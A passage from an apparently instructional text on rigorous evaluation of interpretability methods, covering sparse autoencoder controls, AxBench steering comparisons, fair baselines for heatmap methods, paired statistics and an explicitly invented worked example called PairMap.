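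The controls are also less random than they sound. In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. It can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 allows substantial learning. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637.

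Sparse probing and description scores use only the encoder, which is still trained when the decoder is frozen. The frozen encoder is therefore a stricter control for these metrics, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had a description score above 0.7.

The editing results from other layers show a weakness in the test. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, barely above the score of about 0.5 for changing nothing. One frozen-decoder SAE for Llama explained none of the variance in the activations and still scored 0.485. Small gaps between trained SAEs and controls mean little on this test, because even an SAE that explains no variance can score close to the top.

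These results show that a probing or editing score of 0.7 is not, by itself, evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They do not show that SAEs learn nothing, since trained SAEs significantly outperformed the controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training all three controls alongside any new SAE design and reporting the gap between the SAE and the controls separately for each metric.

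#### Good reconstruction without the right features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE designs on artificial activations, each a sum of about 20 features drawn from 3,200 planted directions. They gave every SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always predicting the average activation.

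When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the planted features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features despite explaining about two thirds of the variance.

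Feature frequencies explain much of the first result. The most common 8% of features account for more than half of all feature activations, so an SAE can reconstruct a lot without finding the rest. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, though explained variance may still help rank designs. On SynthSAEBench with 20 active latents, it ranked the four designs in the same order as feature recovery did.

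TopK succeeded on artificial features but not on real activations, where its restricted versions remained competitive with the trained one. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those of real networks.

### Simple competitors

A control indicates what a meaningless method would score, while a simple competitor tests whether a complicated method is worth the extra effort. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods at detecting a concept in text and at steering a model to include the concept in its answers. The comparison used two Gemma-2 models, two layers in each, and 500 concepts per layer, taken from existing labels of SAE latents. The supervised competitors learned each concept from 72 responses that contained it and 72 that did not.

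The steering test covered 14 strengths and ten instructions. Five of the instructions were used to choose the best strength for each method and concept, and the other five to calculate the score. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. The table shows averages over the four layers.

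| Method | How it works | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructs a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Uses the latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
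| SAE with selection | Picks the latent that best fits the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Trains a classifier on the activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Trains a classifier on the text alone | 0.914 | – |

The SAE lost clearly on detection. Picking a better latent closed most of the gap, so a large part of the problem was in the labels rather than the dictionary. The word counts are a useful control because they do not use the model's activations. Their score of 0.914 means that a method can do well on this detection task without revealing anything about how the model represents a concept.

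On steering, difference in means beat the SAE, but on only 59% of concepts, and the linear probe did worse than the SAE. The claim in the paper's subtitle that "even simple baselines" outperform SAEs is therefore true of some baselines but not all. Prompting is the right competitor when the goal is to control a model, but it is less relevant to a claim about what a latent represents, because a successful prompt reveals nothing about the model's internal features.

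Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that better labels make SAEs much more effective. They matched latents to tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange forums. After discarding rare tags and latents with little estimated effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches. For several forums, the average steering score was about as high as the LoRA score in AxBench, though still below prompting. As a check, they steered with 100 random latents under their original labels, and the results largely agreed with those of Wu and colleagues, so the improvement probably came from the choice of latents and labels.

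Jørgensen and Hansen's reply does not establish that SAEs steer as well as LoRA, because the LoRA score comes from other concepts and layers. Prompting also did better with the new tags, which suggests the tags were easier. The two studies also test different claims. AxBench measures how well a typical labelled latent steers, while Jørgensen and Hansen show that an SAE contains some latents that steer well. To settle the matter, someone would have to train LoRA, ReFT-r1 and difference in means on the same tags.

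Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength separately for each concept.

### Equal terms

A comparison of heatmap methods should use the same baseline, definition of absence and way of altering the input for every method, unless one of these is the proposed improvement. Sarpong and Commey stress these three choices, but several other conditions also have to match.

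If explanation methods are compared only at their usual layers, an effect of the layer can look like an advantage of the method. Grad-CAM normally uses a late layer of the network, while integrated gradients produces a heatmap at the input. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, applied each method at the same layers. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage disappeared when integrated gradients also used the last layer.

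**Output.** Some removal tests record the class score and others the probability. If the network is almost certain, the probability may hardly change until most of the evidence is gone. Studies that record different outputs are therefore not directly comparable.

A heatmap with a value for every pixel can follow the outline of a beak, which is too fine a detail for a heatmap with one value per 16 × 16 patch. If the claim is about which evidence matters rather than sharpness, researchers should average the finer heatmap over the same patches before comparing the two.

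Korznikov and colleagues trained all versions of a sparse autoencoder with identical settings, which isolates the effect of freezing a part. Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately, which is fairer when methods work best with different settings. When methods are tuned separately, each should get the same number of tuning attempts, on data that the final test does not use.

If a new method runs the network 500 times per image and its competitor 200 times, the extra runs could account for the improvement. The competitor should get the same number of runs if it can use them. Otherwise, the results table should show how many runs each method used.

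When a new method changes two things at once, researchers need to test them separately. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied how often an SAE latent that is active for one text stays active for a paraphrase. For rare latents in GPT-2, this share fell from 0.650 to 0.585 as the dictionary and the number of active latents grew together. The drop could easily have been blamed on larger dictionaries, so they trained SAEs with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three numbers of active latents, using three seeds for each. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 lowered the share by 14.8 percentage points on average, while dictionary size changed it by only about 2 points.

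### Settings that change the winner

Researchers also have to choose the test's settings, which can change how explanation methods rank. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, examined 40 ways of filling in removed parts of an image. Different fillings produced contradictory rankings, as did removing the most important features first rather than the least important. Combining both removal orders into one score made the rankings consistent.

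The combined score hides differences like the one between the two orders in the four-patch model, so researchers should also report its two parts.

In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) treated the choice of settings as a form of attack and showed that seemingly harmless changes to a metric's settings could greatly alter the results for several explanation methods. A researcher could exploit this deliberately, or unintentionally by trying settings until the results look sensible. Suppose a new method and its competitor are equally good, and each has an independent 50% chance of winning under each of ten settings. The probability that the new method wins under at least one setting is then 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. Results under real settings are not independent, so the true probability is lower, but still far above one half.

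Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods across many settings instead of one. Researchers can also write down the main setting before the test and report full results for the others.

### Methods trained on the metric that judges them

Removal tests provide weaker evidence for a method trained to do well on them. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) openly describes such a method, AHA, which trains a separate network, the explainer, to produce heatmaps with good deletion and insertion scores for an image classifier.

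Both scores use only the ranking, so small changes to a heatmap usually leave them the same and ordinary training cannot learn from them. AHA therefore uses a soft ranking. Suppose two regions have values of 0.9 and 0.6, and the target values for first and second place are 1 and 0.5. AHA gives each region a share of each place based on how close its value is to that place's target. A temperature setting controls how sharp the ranking is. At a temperature of 0.1, without the random noise used in training, the first region gets 82% of first place and the second gets 18%. The first deletion step then removes 82% of the first region and 18% of the second. These shares change smoothly with the heatmap's values, so training can adjust them.

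The table compares AHA with two competitors on the transformer ViT-B/16, with results averaged over black, grey and blurred replacements. "Probability drop" is the average fall in the predicted class's probability when the image is multiplied by the heatmap. "Probability gain" is the share of images for which the probability rises instead.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Probability drop (lower is better) | Probability gain (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
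|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% | 45.6% | 1.17 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% | 13.3% | 13.6 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% | 36.8% | 0.016 |
| AHA with refinement | 0.121 | 0.649 | 12.5% | 42.3% | 0.55 |

Refined AHA was best on the two scores it was built to optimise, but TIS was better on the other two. MDA also optimises removal scores, separately for each image, but did very badly on the probability measures. Those measures use the heatmap's values as well as its ranking, so a poor result on them does not prove that the ranking is wrong. On a related network, ViT-B/32, refined AHA had the smallest probability drop but not the highest gain.

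Refinement needs particular care because it trains the explainer for three more steps on the image being tested. It raises the insertion score from 0.611 to 0.649, but this mainly shows that the optimisation worked. AHA's time per image excludes training the explainer, which developers must repeat for each classifier.

Schinagl and colleagues removed regions of varying size during training, instead of single pixels, to keep the explainer from learning to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. They also report that ROAD and a comparison with object outlines confirmed AHA's benefits. ROAD is a useful check because it fills the holes differently, though it is still a removal test. Agreement with object outlines is weaker evidence of faithfulness. AHA's explainer contains DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network, so the sharp outlines could come from DINOv3 rather than the classifier. Training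 another explainer for a classifier trained on shuffled labels would help to distinguish these possibilities.

A related problem arises when researchers introduce a method and a metric together. Elisha and colleagues proposed ConEx, a method for finding concept directions, along with two metrics for evaluating them. One is the average cosine similarity between a direction and the activations of image segments that contain the concept. It does not include segments without the concept, so a direction shared by all images could score well. For ConEx, they scored a version of each direction averaged over image positions instead of the original. A new metric can be necessary, but it should first pass tests on controls and on other researchers' methods.

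### Telling a difference from noise

Suppose two methods have these deletion scores on four images, where lower is better.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.425 |
| Method B | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.455 |
| Difference | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

An analysis that treats the two rows as unrelated gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −0.31 to 0.37, because the images vary widely. A paired analysis uses only the differences in the last row and gives an interval of 0.02 to 0.04. When all methods explain the same images, researchers should use a paired test. Wu and colleagues used one in their detection experiment, which tested every method on the same concepts.

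If an explanation method involves training, researchers should train it several times and treat each run as one observation, because an advantage from a single run could be due to a lucky seed, even if it is measured on 10,000 images. The same applies to the network being explained if the claim is about a type of network rather than one trained copy.

With few runs, failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equal. In the BatchTopK results, the trained SAE beat the frozen decoder on probing by 0.029, with standard deviations of 0.026 and 0.014 over three seeds. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.08, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a large one. To claim that a control matches a method, researchers should first decide the largest gap they would consider unimportant, then show that the whole interval lies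 within that margin in either direction.

Testing many comparisons produces false positives. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is 64% even if no method is better than another. Holm's method corrects for this by sorting the p-values and comparing the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

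### What a large benchmark adds

Most papers compare a few methods on a few metrics. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, which covers 17 heatmap methods and 20 metrics on several kinds of networks and data, with 7,560 combinations in total. The metrics often conflicted, so a study that used only a few could easily have produced a misleading ranking. Expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, ranked highest. None of the comparable earlier studies had included it.

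This omission is a good reason to consult a large benchmark when choosing competitors. A benchmark is less useful for picking an overall winner, because if one metric tests the heatmap's ranking and another tests its stability under noise, their average doesn't correspond to any particular claim about the model.

### An invented method, from its claim to its results table

Occlusion gives zero to the redundant patches A and B in the four-patch model. An invented method, PairMap, tries to fix this by removing pairs of neighbouring patches as well as single ones. Let dᵢ be the fall in the class score when patch i is removed alone, and dᵢⱼ the fall when i and j are removed together. The value of patch i is

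φᵢ = dᵢ + ½ · Σ (dᵢⱼ − dᵢ − dⱼ), summed over the neighbours j of i

If the four patches form a square with A next to B, A and B each get ½ · (2 − 0 − 0) = 1, C gets 1 and D gets 0. These values are the Shapley heatmap.

**Stating the claim.** PairMap's developers claim that, for bird classifiers, it finds evidence duplicated in neighbouring patches and that this makes its ranking of patches more faithful than occlusion's. The second claim fails if the confidence interval for PairMap's lead over occlusion includes zero.

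PairMap's competitors are two controls (a random order and an edge detector), two established methods (Grad-CAM and integrated gradients) and an ablation baseline (occlusion). On a grid of 14 × 14 patches, PairMap needs 561 runs of the network: one for the full image, 196 for single patches and 364 for pairs. Occlusion gets the same number of runs and uses the extra ones to remove patches at shifted positions.

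A fair comparison tests all methods under the same conditions. Every method explains the score of the predicted class in the same five networks, which differ only in their training seed. The developers average every heatmap over the same patches. They tune each method on 500 images, with ten attempts per method, and count the choice of layer as a setting. They then test the methods on 1,000 other images.

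The comparison uses a fixed set of tests. The main measure is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, with removed patches filled in from their neighbours. Ranking the patches at random gives a score of about 0. The developers repeat the test with a blurred fill.

They test the first claim separately, using networks trained on images with stickers in two neighbouring patches, where either sticker is enough to identify the class. They keep only images where removing one sticker leaves the prediction unchanged but removing both changes it. The score is the share of these images in which the two patches with stickers rank highest.

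**Report everything.** The numbers in this table are invented too.

| Ranking | Main measure | PairMap's lead (95% interval) | Blurred filling | Both stickers found | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairMap | 0.41 | – | 0.33 | 91% | 561 |
| Occlusion | 0.40 | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | 0.34 | 12% | 561 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.35 | 0.06 (0.04 to 0.08) | 0.30 | 74% | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.16) | 0.25 | 63% | 50 |
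| Edge detector | 0.08 | 0.33 (0.30 to 0.36) | 0.07 | 3% | 0 |
| Random order | 0.00 | 0.41 (0.39 to 0.43) | 0.00 | 0% | 0 |

The intervals treat each network as one observation. PairMap's average leads over occlusion on the five networks were 0.03, 0.01, 0.00, 0.02 and −0.01, so its interval for that comparison includes zero. The leads over Grad-CAM and integrated gradients remain significant after Holm's correction for the three planned comparisons.

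Leaving out the occlusion row would make PairMap look like a clear success. The full results support the claim that PairMap finds duplicated evidence in neighbouring patches, but not that it ranks patches better on bird photographs, perhaps because few of these photographs contain such evidence. To test this explanation, the developers could check whether PairMap does better on images with large pair effects. They would need new images, because the idea came from these results.
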